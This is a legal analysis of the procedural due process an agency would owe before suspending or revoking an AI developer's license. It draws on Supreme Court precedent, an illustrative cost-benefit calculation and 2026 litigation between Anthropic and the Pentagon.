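The rule that government may sometimes act before holding a hearing is much older than Mathews balancing. In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), city health officers went to a warehouse and demanded 47 barrels of poultry, which they called putrid and meant to destroy. The company argued that there was no emergency, because the poultry would keep for three months in cold storage and that left time for a hearing. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that the legislature had wide discretion over whether to require a hearing before spoiled food was destroyed, and noted that somebody would have had to guard the barrels in the meantime. The owner could sue afterwards, and the officers would then have to prove to a jury that the food was unfit to eat.

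The city had also stopped all the warehouse's other business until the company gave up the poultry. The Court said this seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", though the company's lawyer had not pressed the point and the decision did not depend on it. An AI agency should still take the remark seriously. Evidence that one of Oxbow's models is dangerous may justify taking that model offline at once, but it is a poor reason to close the whole company without a hearing.

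An AI model is also easier to guard than the barrels were. Oxbow can stop serving customers and keep the weights intact, which protects the public from misuse through Oxbow's service and leaves the model available for experts to test at the hearing.

The clearest modern rule on timing comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988). The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, suspended the president of a small Iowa bank after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements to the agency. The Court unanimously upheld the suspension, holding that a hearing may wait until after the government acts "in limited cases demanding prompt action". To delay the hearing, the government needs an important interest and "a substantial assurance that the deprivation is not baseless or unwarranted". The indictment gave that assurance because the grand jury, an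 independent body, had found probable cause.

*Mallen* also sets out how to judge the wait for a hearing. A court considers how important the private interest is and how much delay harms it, how the government justifies the delay, and how likely the first decision is to be wrong. The statute gave the agency 30 days to hold the hearing and another 60 to decide, and the Court accepted all 90. It thought that a suspended banker benefits from an unhurried decision, because an agency forced to decide while still unsure may leave the suspension in place. The Court also found no automatic right to present live testimony.

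Ninety days might be too long for some AI suspensions. By the time Oxbow's model returned, customers could have moved to a newer rival, and the company would have suffered much of the penalty before the agency proved its case, which was the problem in *Barchi*. The agency would also find it hard to match the grand jury indictment in *Mallen* if its only evidence was a report by its own staff. A finding from an outside laboratory would strengthen its case.

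Most of these cases concern temporary measures. In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed a state to suspend a tenured employee without pay before any notice or hearing, on the facts of that case. *Loudermill* requires at least a limited hearing before the state fires such an employee. *Dixon* allowed a revocation with no prior hearing, but the rule was nearly automatic and the facts were undisputed. An agency that fears a model will therefore usually face less legal risk if it suspends the license, holds a prompt hearing, and revokes only after that.

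Mark and Scher treat a hearing after termination as insufficient unless more procedure would burden the government excessively. That standard is too strict for full hearings, because the Court ordinarily requires less before an agency acts, but it is about right for giving the licensee any chance to respond.

### Three ways Oxbow could lose its license

Suppose that Oxbow must send the agency its test results every quarter, and the agency has no record of receiving one set by the deadline. A court would probably require notice and an opportunity to reply in writing before the revocation, but not a live hearing. Oxbow has a great deal to lose. The most likely mistake is that Oxbow ran the tests and somebody misfiled the report, which an exchange of letters would catch. A late report is not dangerous in itself, so the agency has no strong reason to hurry. The agency would rely on *Dixon*, but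 Love could contest his convictions in court before they counted against him, and Oxbow has not yet had a chance to explain the missing report.

If Oxbow admits that it missed the deadline, only the penalty is in dispute. If revocation is automatic, *Dixon* suggests that Oxbow has no right to appear and ask for leniency. If the agency can choose between a fine and revocation, Oxbow can cite *Loudermill*, where the Court said the only meaningful time to argue for a lighter penalty is likely to be before the decision takes effect.

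Now suppose the agency's evaluators conclude that Oxbow's model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, and Oxbow says the test was flawed. The risk of error is much higher here. In *Mathews* the Court trusted "routine, standard, and unbiased" medical reports, but tests for dangerous capabilities are not yet routine or standard. Much of the dispute would still suit a paper hearing, since both sides could submit test designs, transcripts and expert reports. If the finding is right, the government's interest is also at its strongest. *Barchi* fits well, so a court would probably allow an immediate suspension on the word of a qualified evaluator who followed a published procedure. The full hearing would have to follow within weeks, before any permanent revocation.

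In a third case, the ground for revocation is that Oxbow broke a license condition requiring it to protect its model weights from theft. The procedure Oxbow is due depends on how the breach has been established. If a court has found the facts, or Oxbow has admitted them, a hearing would have little left to decide, and under *Dixon* the agency could probably revoke the license before holding one. If the only proof is the agency's own investigation, the breach is still an allegation, and Oxbow should first get the evidence and a chance to answer it. Urgency also depends on whether Oxbow has fixed the security weakness. If it hasn't, the agency may be justified in suspending the license the same day. If it fixed the weakness months ago, waiting a few more weeks will do little harm.

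### An illustrative calculation

It is possible to put numbers on the three factors, which makes it clearer how they interact. All the figures below are invented.

Oxbow's license is worth $100 million a month. A wrongful revocation lasts six months before a court reverses it (a real lawsuit could take longer), so a mistake costs the company $600 million. Without a prior hearing the agency is wrong 10% of the time, and a month-long hearing reduces this to 4%. The hearing therefore prevents a $600 million loss in 6% of cases, so it is worth $36 million to the company on average.

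The model stays in use during that month. If the agency is right about the danger, there is a 0.1% chance of a $50 billion disaster in that time, an expected cost of $50 million. The agency is right 90% of the time, so the delay has an expected cost of $45 million. This is $9 million more than the hearing is worth, so the agency should revoke first.

If a two-week paper hearing would catch the same errors as the month-long hearing, the delay would cost half as much, $22.5 million, and the hearing would still be worth $36 million. Unlike the month-long hearing, it would be worth more than the delay costs, so the agency should hear Oxbow before revoking its license.

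Both results depend on the 0.1%, a number that nobody can measure well. The table changes it and leaves everything else alone.

| Chance of disaster per month | Cost of a one-month delay | Cost of a two-week delay | Is a prior hearing worth $36 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $4.5 million | $2.25 million | Yes, at either length |
| 0.05% | $22.5 million | $11.25 million | Yes, at either length |
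| 0.1% | $45 million | $22.5 million | Only the two-week hearing |
| 0.2% | $90 million | $45 million | No |
| 1% | $450 million | $225 million | No |

The month-long hearing stops being worthwhile at a risk of 0.08%, and the two-week hearing at 0.16%. Experts could easily disagree about the risk by a factor of ten, which is more than enough to change whether either hearing is worthwhile. The error rates are at least as uncertain. *Mathews* concerned a program with millions of recipients and years of records, yet the parties' figures for how often the agency reversed itself ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on what they counted. An agency that has never revoked an AI license has no records from which to estimate its error rate.

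The calculation is more useful for deciding how long a hearing should last. At a 0.1% monthly risk, each day of delay costs about $1.5 million, so a hearing that catches these errors is worth holding if it takes less than 24 days. At a 1% monthly risk, the limit is a little over two days. A two-day exchange of documents would catch fewer mistakes than a longer hearing, but it would probably catch a misfiled report.

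Suspension changes the result even more. Suppose the agency suspends the license at once and holds the month-long hearing while the model is offline. The 0.1% chance of disaster during that month no longer matters. A mistaken suspension would cost Oxbow $100 million, so with a 10% chance of error, the expected cost is $10 million. The hearing is still worth $36 million. On these numbers, holding the hearing before suspending the license is better only if the monthly chance of disaster is below about 0.02%.

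The Court approved roughly this arrangement in *Mallen*, but the calculation may understate the losses it would cause. Customers who leave during a one-month suspension may never come back, so a mistaken suspension could cost Oxbow nearly as much as a mistaken revocation. The calculation also leaves out the chance that a hearing wrongly clears a dangerous model.

### Mashaw's critique

The best-known criticism of the test is the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw's *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication in Mathews v. Eldridge*, published in 1976, the same year as the decision. Mashaw argued that the Court had treated fair procedure as a matter of costs and benefits, in which a hearing is valuable only because it prevents mistakes. He thought this left out other reasons for hearings, including respect for a person's dignity, equal treatment and legal tradition. He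 also doubted that judges could get the information such a calculation needs, and the table above suggests he was right.

Justice Stewart wrote in *Mackey* that a hearing protects "not simply against the risk of an erroneous decision" but also against officials' "overbearing concern for efficiency". In his view, deciding someone's individual case without listening to them offends basic fairness, even if the decision is correct.

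Powell's opinion partly answers the criticism that the test is only arithmetic. He wrote that such cases involve more than an "ad hoc weighing" of burdens against interests, and that the final question is when fairness requires court-like procedures. A judge can treat the factors as considerations without putting a dollar value on each. The Court gave a blunter answer in *Dixon*, where it saw little point in a hearing that could not change the result. Dignity is also hard to turn into a rule, because it explains why a person should have a hearing but gives a judge little help in deciding whether the hearing should last an hour or a month.

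The dignity argument is weaker for Oxbow than it was for Eldridge, because a corporation cannot feel humiliated. Equal treatment matters more. If officials might favor one developer over another, a hearing makes them state their reasons and evidence, which may let competitors and the public see whether the agency applies the same standard to everyone. Mathews balancing covers part of this concern, since a revocation that punishes a political enemy is usually also a mistake under the licensing law. But a biased agency might revoke Oxbow's license on accurate grounds while overlooking the same grounds in a rival's case, and a test limited to errors in Oxbow's case would miss that.

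### Would a claimed catastrophe always win?

Another weakness of the calculation is that a large enough disaster can outweigh anything. A one-in-a-million chance of a $50 trillion catastrophe has the same expected cost as a 0.1% chance of a $50 billion one. If courts simply multiplied the numbers, an agency could justify skipping the hearing by describing a worse disaster, and it would need less evidence as the disaster got worse.

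Mark and Scher come close to this reasoning when they defend emergency terminations. They argue that the government may seize diseased food without a prior hearing, and that misaligned AI is far more dangerous. They may be right about the outcome, but the size of the danger is only part of why inspectors can act first. An inspector can usually tell whether chicken is rotten, and in *Cold Storage* the owner could make the officers prove it to a jury afterwards. It is much harder to tell whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. Mark and Scher also say the government would need evidence of an impending emergency, and this condition is more important than the comparison with food.

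Case law limits the argument from catastrophe in three ways. *Mallen* requires substantial assurance that the action has a sound basis, however serious the threat. The third *Mathews* factor covers only the burdens and harms that the extra procedure would cause. If a catastrophe could not happen during a two-week hearing, or a suspension would prevent it, then its size is no reason to deny the hearing. Urgency can justify delaying a hearing but not eliminating it. The Court noted in *Mathews* that it has consistently required "some form of hearing" before a person finally loses a property interest.

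Judges may apply these limits gently. The Court in *Cold Storage* left the question of emergency largely to the legislature, and *Mackey* gives officials wide leeway on public safety. Few judges will want to keep a model online when government scientists have sworn that it could help kill thousands of people. An agency with a credible expert report will probably win on immediate suspension. Its case becomes much weaker if it then refuses to show Oxbow the evidence or lets months pass without a hearing, because the danger no longer justifies the delay once the model is offline.

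## What did courts decide in 2026 when the government acted against an AI company without a hearing?

The most important 2026 dispute began when the Pentagon labeled Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of military contracts before hearing its side. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that this violated due process. Four weeks later, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that a parallel order, issued the same week as the label, did not. None of the 2026 cases involved revoking a license, because no American AI developer has one yet.

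Both courts had to decide when the government may act against a company first and give it a hearing only afterwards. Oxbow would raise the same question in court if an agency revoked its license overnight. The answer depends partly on older cases about government blacklists, which the Washington court had applied to a Chinese company that August.

### Hesai and DJI

Every year the Secretary of Defense must publish a list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. A listed company cannot contract with the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security, and it loses access to some Energy Department grants and loans. In January 2024 the Secretary listed Hesai, which makes laser sensors for self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems. Hesai sued, and that October the Secretary withdrew the listing and immediately issued a new one with extra reasons and evidence, which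 Hesai saw only after the decision was final.

On August 18, 2026, three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit held unanimously that the way the Department of Defense listed Hesai denied the company due process. Judge Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, found a protected liberty interest under the stigma-plus test, because the listing hurt Hesai's reputation and automatically disqualified it from government contracts. Hesai did not have to name a contract it wanted, since losing the right to compete was enough. Before making the listing final, the Secretary had to tell Hesai what he planned to do, show it the unclassified material he meant to rely on, and let it reply at least in writing.

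These requirements come from *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (*NCRI*, 2001). The State Department had designated two groups together as a foreign terrorist organization. The D.C. Circuit held that the department should have given them notice and a chance to reply before the designation, unless it showed a "particularized need" to wait. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the same court applied the rule to a presidential order that barred a company from acquiring four others. *Ralls* is the closest of these cases to a revocation, because the company was defending property rather than its reputation.

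The Pentagon argued in *Hesai* that national security justified skipping the earlier steps, and that a company with advance notice might hide its ties to China by spinning off assets or concealing who owns it. Garcia accepted that such a danger can justify delay, and cited a case in which officers seized a yacht without warning because the owner could have sailed it away. But Garcia found that a general reference to national security was not enough, and that the Secretary had not explained how a publicly traded company already on the list would use a warning to escape.

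The Pentagon also argued that the error was harmless because Hesai had not said what evidence it would have offered. The court refused to assume that a reply would have changed nothing, especially because Hesai had never had a chance to answer the new reasons. But the court left the 2024 listing in place while the process was repeated properly by the Secretary, who had by then also put the company on the 2026 list.

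Four days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had rejected a due process claim from DJI, a Chinese drone maker on the same list. The Pentagon had listed DJI three times without advance notice. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) did not decide whether that was fair, because DJI had not established a protected interest. A company can establish one under the stigma-plus test by showing that the government automatically excluded it from some contracts, or that the stigma largely shut it out of its trade. DJI argued only the second on appeal. The company had lost major customers, but according to testimony the court cited, it still held 90% of the global consumer drone market.

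DJI was just as ineligible for Pentagon contracts as Hesai. Its lawyers mentioned this but built no argument on it, so the court treated the argument as forfeited. The cases therefore had opposite results mostly because the lawyers pleaded them differently. A large AI developer could lose billions of dollars and still have plenty of business left, so its safer argument is that it lost a legal right, regardless of how well the rest of the company is doing.

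### How the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, began as a contract negotiation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputed. The department had used a government version of Claude since March 2025, whose terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the department asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, saying that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate AI surveillance. The department believed that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations.

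On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the designation, that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and that the decision was final.

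The supporting analysis came afterwards, in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. In it, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, called Anthropic a "hostile party" that could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Hegseth signed a formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day.

Anthropic had to sue twice because the Pentagon relied on two statutes. Its suit in the San Francisco trial court challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and the announcements of February 27. All challenges under the other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, must go to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic sought early relief in both courts. The trial court blocked the government's actions on March 26, but the D.C. Circuit declined to do so on April 8.

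### The ruling in California

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment, a ruling without trial, on nearly all its claims. On due process, she first followed *Hesai* in finding that Anthropic had a protected interest, because the government had officially branded it an "adversary" and taken away its right to compete for federal work or to work with defense contractors. The government argued that Anthropic had suffered no real stigma, because its revenue had grown between April and June. Lin gave this little weight, since a preliminary injunction had protected the company throughout that period.

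Anthropic also argued that it had a property interest, but Lin did not rule on that argument because the liberty interest was enough. Her ruling therefore leaves open whether a company has a property interest in a government approval, and whether a developer that had not been publicly accused could have won.

Lin then applied Mathews balancing. She thought that the interests on both sides could be very weighty, and that an earlier chance to respond would have exposed a basic technical mistake. Michael had warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might shut Claude down or change its behavior in the middle of an operation. According to declarations that the government did not rebut, Anthropic cannot do this. Once the Pentagon installs a model on its systems, the model does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it or see how the military uses it. To change the model's behavior, Anthropic must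 train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it.

By the time of the ruling, the government had stopped defending the shutdown theory and argued instead that Anthropic might build hidden weaknesses into a future version. That worry is more plausible, because outsiders have trouble detecting some effects of training. Lin answered that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version, so it had time to hear from Anthropic first. She also took Michael's March 4 email telling Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal as evidence that the stated fear was a pretext.

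The government said that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration or go to court afterwards. Lin held that these remedies are enough only when the government has a strong reason to act first, such as a risk that a suspected terrorist group will move its money. She found no comparable urgency, and no sign that a need for secrecy had prevented earlier notice, since the government later filed its whole administrative record on the public docket. She accepted that many designations under section 3252 could lawfully be made without warning, for example when the target is a foreign actor without due process rights, but Anthropic was a domestic company that did a lot of business with the federal government.

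Hegseth's ultimatum told Anthropic on February 24 what would happen if it refused, but not that the government considered Claude a security risk. Anthropic and the Pentagon had been arguing for months about contract terms. According to the undisputed account of the February 24 meeting, Hegseth did not call Claude unsafe or insecure, and the claim about disabling it first appeared in writing on March 2. Anthropic could hardly have corrected a mistake in that claim before seeing it. If an AI agency told Oxbow only "comply by Friday or lose your license," Oxbow would not know what mistakes to correct either.

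Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech, that the company did not meet the definition in section 3252, and that the designation was arbitrary. The Pentagon had not shown that it considered milder measures, and Michael had written a risk assessment that the Pentagon's rules assign to the intelligence under secretary. Lin also applied section 558(b) of the APA, which forbids an agency to impose a sanction without legal authority, to the Pentagon and eight civilian agencies, all of which had ordered an end to the use of Claude. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had violated the separation of powers, and the Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude in the ordinary way.

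### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion under section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. This law normally requires an agency to give a supplier notice and a chance to respond before deciding whether to exclude it. The head of the agency may delay the notice if "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, but must then provide it as soon as practicable.

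Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao of the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on September 25, 2026, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Katsas wrote that the due process claim failed because the Pentagon had "promptly notified the company of the exclusion and its supporting rationale" and then let it contest the decision fairly. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a post on the news blog Bot Mutiny that quotes the opinion at length, reports that the majority thought the need to move quickly justified acting before hearing from Anthropic.

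Anthropic received notice by email the day after the determination. The Pentagon sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to reconsider. The company then filed a second petition challenging that refusal (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), and the court decided the two petitions together. About three months passed between the exclusion and the Pentagon's final answer, close to the 90 days that the Supreme Court accepted for the suspended banker in *Mallen*. But a grand jury had indicted the banker before his suspension, while the case against Anthropic came from an official on the other side of its contract talks.

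Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon had wrongly used the statute's urgency exception to avoid giving advance notice. The majority held that any such error was harmless. Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge" before the Secretary (quoted in Bot Mutiny), so it could no longer show that an earlier opportunity would have helped.

The court also gave the government considerable deference. The CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, notes in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority called for "more deference" on national security assessments. The majority let Hegseth make what it called "a clean break" with Anthropic without first studying every way each contractor used Claude.

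Katsas pointed to some evidence of a real problem. Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and a dispute about whether its contract barred using Claude in a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. Bot Mutiny reports that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in such an operation, and that the company suggested this reflected a misunderstanding. In the California case, it was undisputed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

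Henderson's dissent is less useful to a future license holder than its strong language suggests, because, according to CCIA, it dealt entirely with the definition of a supply chain risk. She argued that the statute covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", as CCIA quotes her, and that this doesn't describe a supplier who openly enforces its contract. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. No judge on the panel sided with Anthropic on the timing of the hearing.

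### Why the two courts disagreed

The wording of the two statutes explains part of the difference. Under section 3252, the Pentagon must identify a risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin thought this covered covert attacks, not an open refusal to change a contract. Section 4713 applies to "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, and the D.C. Circuit majority held that this requires no bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. A company can therefore be a supply chain risk under one statute but not the other.

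The scope of each case helps explain why the courts disagreed about due process. The definitions do not, because the Fifth Amendment is the same in both courts. Lin reviewed the formal designation, a ban across the whole government, and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic. The ban and the order came with no agency procedure, before or after, and the government conceded that no statute authorized the order. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, made under a law with a procedure for replying.

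The judges also focused on different technical facts. Lin emphasized that Anthropic cannot change a model already on a military system. Katsas emphasized that Anthropic shapes every new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old software forever. Both statements are true, and together they suggest a future risk. That risk may be a good reason to look for another supplier, but it is a weaker reason to skip a week of notice.

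The urgency of the danger remains disputed. The Pentagon allowed itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, and Anthropic argued that this contradicted the claim of a pressing danger. The government can reasonably answer that replacing software already in use takes time, while every new project built on it makes the eventual removal harder. That could justify an immediate freeze on new work, but it does not obviously justify permanently excluding the company before it has seen the evidence.

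The ruling is also hard to reconcile with *Hesai*, which different judges on the same court had decided 38 days earlier. In *Hesai*, the court required a specific reason for delay and refused to assume that a reply would have made no difference. The best distinction is that Anthropic did eventually reply, and Secretary Hegseth considered and rejected its arguments, while Hesai had no chance to answer the evidence behind its new listing. But Hegseth had publicly called his decision final before the formal process started, and he was defending it in two lawsuits when he reconsidered it. If rejecting a company's arguments afterward always makes the missing notice harmless, an agency has little reason to give notice first.

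Anthropic made a similar argument on October 13, when it asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarizes the petition, in which Anthropic argued that Hegseth invoked urgency in "a single conclusory sentence" and that an American company received less protection than groups accused of foreign terrorism. These are one party's characterizations, but the comparison with those groups is fair given the rule in NCRI. If Hegseth's claim of urgency was just one conclusory sentence, it is difficult to see how the Pentagon showed a particularized need.

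The court had not announced a decision on the petition by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. For now, the September decision carries more legal weight than Lin's because a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. The September decision would matter most if Congress sent appeals over AI licenses to the D.C. Circuit, as it has done with appeals from many other federal agencies.

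### The export-control order

The government action that came closest to suspending a license, the Commerce Department's export-control order of June 12, 2026, never produced a judgment. The order took two of Anthropic's models offline. Anthropic and the government negotiated, and the restriction ended on June 30. Ordinary customers could not use the models for those 18 days, whereas the Pentagon's designation had left Anthropic free to sell to anyone outside military contracting.

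Anthropic had far fewer procedural rights against this order than Oxbow would have in an ordinary revocation. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821, the department's functions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 are exempt from most of the APA, including sections 553 through 559 and 701 through 706. The exemption removes the APA's warning letter requirement, its formal hearing rules, and its provisions on stays and judicial review.

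The same export law does require a hearing on the record before the department imposes a civil penalty, which can include revoking an exporter's license. So the department needs a hearing to fine a company for breaking the rules, but not to bring the company's product under them. This difference makes sense for a general list of sensitive goods, which officials may have to update quickly for foreign policy reasons. It is harder to defend when the new restriction affects one company's products and takes them off the domestic market.

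The exemption cannot override the Fifth Amendment, so Anthropic could still have brought a constitutional claim. It would first have had to show a protected interest, and without a license it might have cited its customer contracts. The government would have answered that courts give officials wide latitude in foreign affairs, and that an export rule regulates a product without accusing its maker of wrongdoing. *Hesai* would have helped Anthropic less than it did in the Pentagon case, because an export control need not carry a damaging label.

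Negotiation was also probably much faster than a lawsuit would have been. In the Pentagon dispute, the D.C. Circuit took four weeks just to deny Anthropic's emergency request, ten days longer than the export restriction lasted. But because the export dispute was settled, no judge tested the government's reasons, and the next developer has no ruling to cite.

### Applying the rulings to a license

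Oxbow could establish a protected interest more easily than Anthropic did, because a license revocable only for cause is property and Oxbow would not have to prove that anyone had damaged its reputation. *Ralls* shows that the D.C. Circuit requires disclosure and a chance to reply in property cases too, even when the president acts on national security grounds.

The private interest would usually also be greater. The Pentagon was acting partly as a customer, and even Lin agreed that it could choose its suppliers. An agency that revokes a deployment license stops the developer from selling to anyone. But a licensing agency might have much better evidence of urgency. A test result showing that Oxbow's model can help users build a biological weapon is the kind of specific reason that the Pentagon lacked in *Hesai*.

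The mistake in Michael's memorandum is the strongest practical argument for hearing from the developer early. Officials misunderstood a basic fact about how Anthropic delivers its product, and they could have found the error by sending the company the four-page memorandum for comment. An AI agency would employ more specialists, but it could still confuse a model with the service built around it, or test a version that customers cannot use.

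A right to see only the unclassified evidence may be worth little if the important evidence is secret. In DJI's case, the Pentagon blacked out its entire explanation for one required finding. The court sent that issue back to the trial judge, who may examine the classified version and decide how much of it DJI or its lawyers can see. Tests of what a model knows about biological weapons would raise the same problem, because a full description of its correct answers could help an attacker. The agency could still tell Oxbow which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were active, and how it scored the answers.

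Oxbow would also probably gain less from a purely procedural victory than Anthropic won in California. Lin set the designation aside because she found it wrong in substance as well as procedure, and she distinguished *Hesai* on that ground. If the only error were a missing hearing, a court could follow *Hesai* and leave the revocation in force, keeping Oxbow's model offline while the agency holds the hearing.

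## What hearing must the agency give before it revokes?

Under the Constitution, the minimum hearing Oxbow must receive depends on a case-by-case balance. The APA is more specific, but how much it adds depends on the wording of the licensing law. Section 558(c) protects federal license holders even if that law contains no mention of a hearing, but the trial-like procedure of sections 554, 556 and 557 applies only if Congress has called for it.

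### The warning and its exceptions

Section 558(c) in govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* covers the "withdrawal, suspension, revocation, or annulment" of a license. A temporary suspension, like a revocation, therefore needs a written warning unless an exception applies. Because the warning must describe "facts or conduct", a letter that said only that Oxbow's model was unsafe would probably be too vague. A letter that identified the version, the test and the score would be specific enough.

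The first exception, willfulness, does not require bad intent. The Federal Communications Commission's *Order on Revocation and Termination* (2021) quotes a line of cases in which courts applied it to a prohibited act committed through "careless disregard" of the law. Oxbow's managers acted willfully if they skipped a required test to meet a launch date, but not if they tested properly and the model later showed an ability that nobody had detected.

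The D.C. Circuit ruled in *Finer Foods Sales Co. v. Block* (1983) that the agency does not have to hold a hearing on willfulness before it relies on the exception. The agency can skip the letter on its own judgment and defend that choice later. Under ATF's rule for explosives licenses, an official who skips the letter must allege willfulness or public interest in the revocation notice, so the holder knows which exception to contest.

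The exception for public health, interest or safety is much broader, and an agency created to control dangerous models could claim it in almost every case. Sending the letter anyway would often be wise, since waiting a few days for a reply does the public little harm once the model is offline.

### Curing a dangerous capability

A company that has failed to file a report can "achieve compliance" by filing it, but the phrase is harder to apply when the fault is something a trained model can do. The statute refers to compliance with "all lawful requirements", so the answer depends on how the licensing law describes the fault.

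Suppose the law forbids Oxbow to offer a service that gives serious help with biological weapons. Oxbow could add a filter that blocks dangerous requests, or restrict biology questions to vetted laboratories, and then test the service again. If the law instead forbids any model *capable* of giving such help, a filter may not count, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Oxbow would have to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version. Retraining could take weeks, and Oxbow would then have to show that the ability was gone and not merely hidden. If Oxbow had published the weights, it could do nothing about the copies other people held.

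The agency need not offer a second chance to a license holder who couldn't use it. The FCC quotes *Atlantic Richfield Co. v. United States* (1985), in which the D.C. Circuit limited these protections to holders who might prove compliance or could still put their "house in lawful order". A trained capability is harder to fix than missing paperwork, but developers can often do something about it, so Oxbow should usually get a second chance. ATF's 15 days would be far too short for retraining. An AI law could set a longer cure period that runs while the model is offline, and specify who repeats the test.

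The law should also say whether the agency can revoke a license when the developer has done nothing wrong. Federal drug law allows the government to revoke a pharmacy's registration if the pharmacy "has committed such acts" as make the registration contrary to the public interest, as the Fifth Circuit (2026) explained. Under that wording, Oxbow could argue that an unexpected capability is not an act. The FCC claims a wider power over telephone carriers, which covers circumstances outside a carrier's control. Congress could avoid Oxbow's argument by making a dangerous capability itself a ground for revocation.

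### Short licenses and the renewal rule

If a license holder files a "timely and sufficient" renewal application, then under section 558(c) a license for "an activity of a continuing nature" does not expire until the agency makes its final decision. Suppose Oxbow's twelve-month license ends on June 30 and it applies for renewal in April, as the agency's rules require. Evaluators find a worrying result in May, and the dispute lasts until November. Oxbow may lawfully keep selling access to its model throughout. To stop it sooner, the agency must suspend the license, which requires either a written warning or an exception to the warning requirement.

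A developer that applies for renewal on time keeps its license while the agency decides, so it gains from every delay. This weakens Mark and Scher's suggestion that licenses should lapse unless renewed. Shorter terms could lengthen the delays if they left the agency with a backlog of renewals.

The application must follow the agency's rules, so the agency could treat it as incomplete until it contains full test results. Congress could also exempt AI licenses from the renewal rule if it did so expressly. A license for a single training run might fall outside the rule anyway because the run has a natural end, but selling access to a finished model is plainly a continuing activity.

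A holder that misses the deadline loses this protection, though the consequences may be mild. Law360's *FCC Fines Undersea Cable Cos. For Expired Landing Licenses* describes a cable company and three co-licensees that failed to renew on time, settled with the FCC and split a $45,000 fine.

Congress might instead write a license that ends automatically if the holder breaks a particular condition, such as keeping its model weights secure. The FCC maintains that section 558(c) gives no one a right to escape such a condition. That argument is plausible when the breach is obvious, but if the holder denies the breach, someone still needs a fair way to decide whether it happened, even if the result is called a termination.

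Short license terms have one advantage for the agency. Oxbow is the applicant at renewal, so it would probably have to prove that it qualifies, whereas in a revocation the agency has to prove its case.

### Which words require a formal hearing

A licensing law that repeated section 554's words, "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing", would leave little doubt that the agency must hold a formal hearing. Many statutes use only "hearing" or "public hearing", and courts have disagreed about whether those terms require one.

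The Supreme Court considered similar wording in *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway Co.* (1973). A statute let a federal commission act "after hearing", and the commission set the charges that railroads paid for keeping one another's freight cars. The Court held that written submissions were enough. But the commission was making a general rule, and people have a stronger claim to a trial-like hearing when an agency judges their individual conduct.

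For individual cases, the appeals courts took three approaches. In *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League v. Costle* (1978), the First Circuit presumed that "hearing" meant a formal one unless Congress indicated otherwise. The Seventh Circuit presumed the opposite in *City of West Chicago v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1983), which concerned a license for nuclear materials. In *Chemical Waste Management v. EPA* (1989), the D.C. Circuit accepted the agency's own reading if it was reasonable, an approach the First Circuit later adopted. The Supreme Court ended this kind of deference in 2024, so judges must now decide for themselves what an unclear "hearing" clause means. A drafter who leaves the word undefined risks a lawsuit over procedure before anyone considers whether the model is safe.

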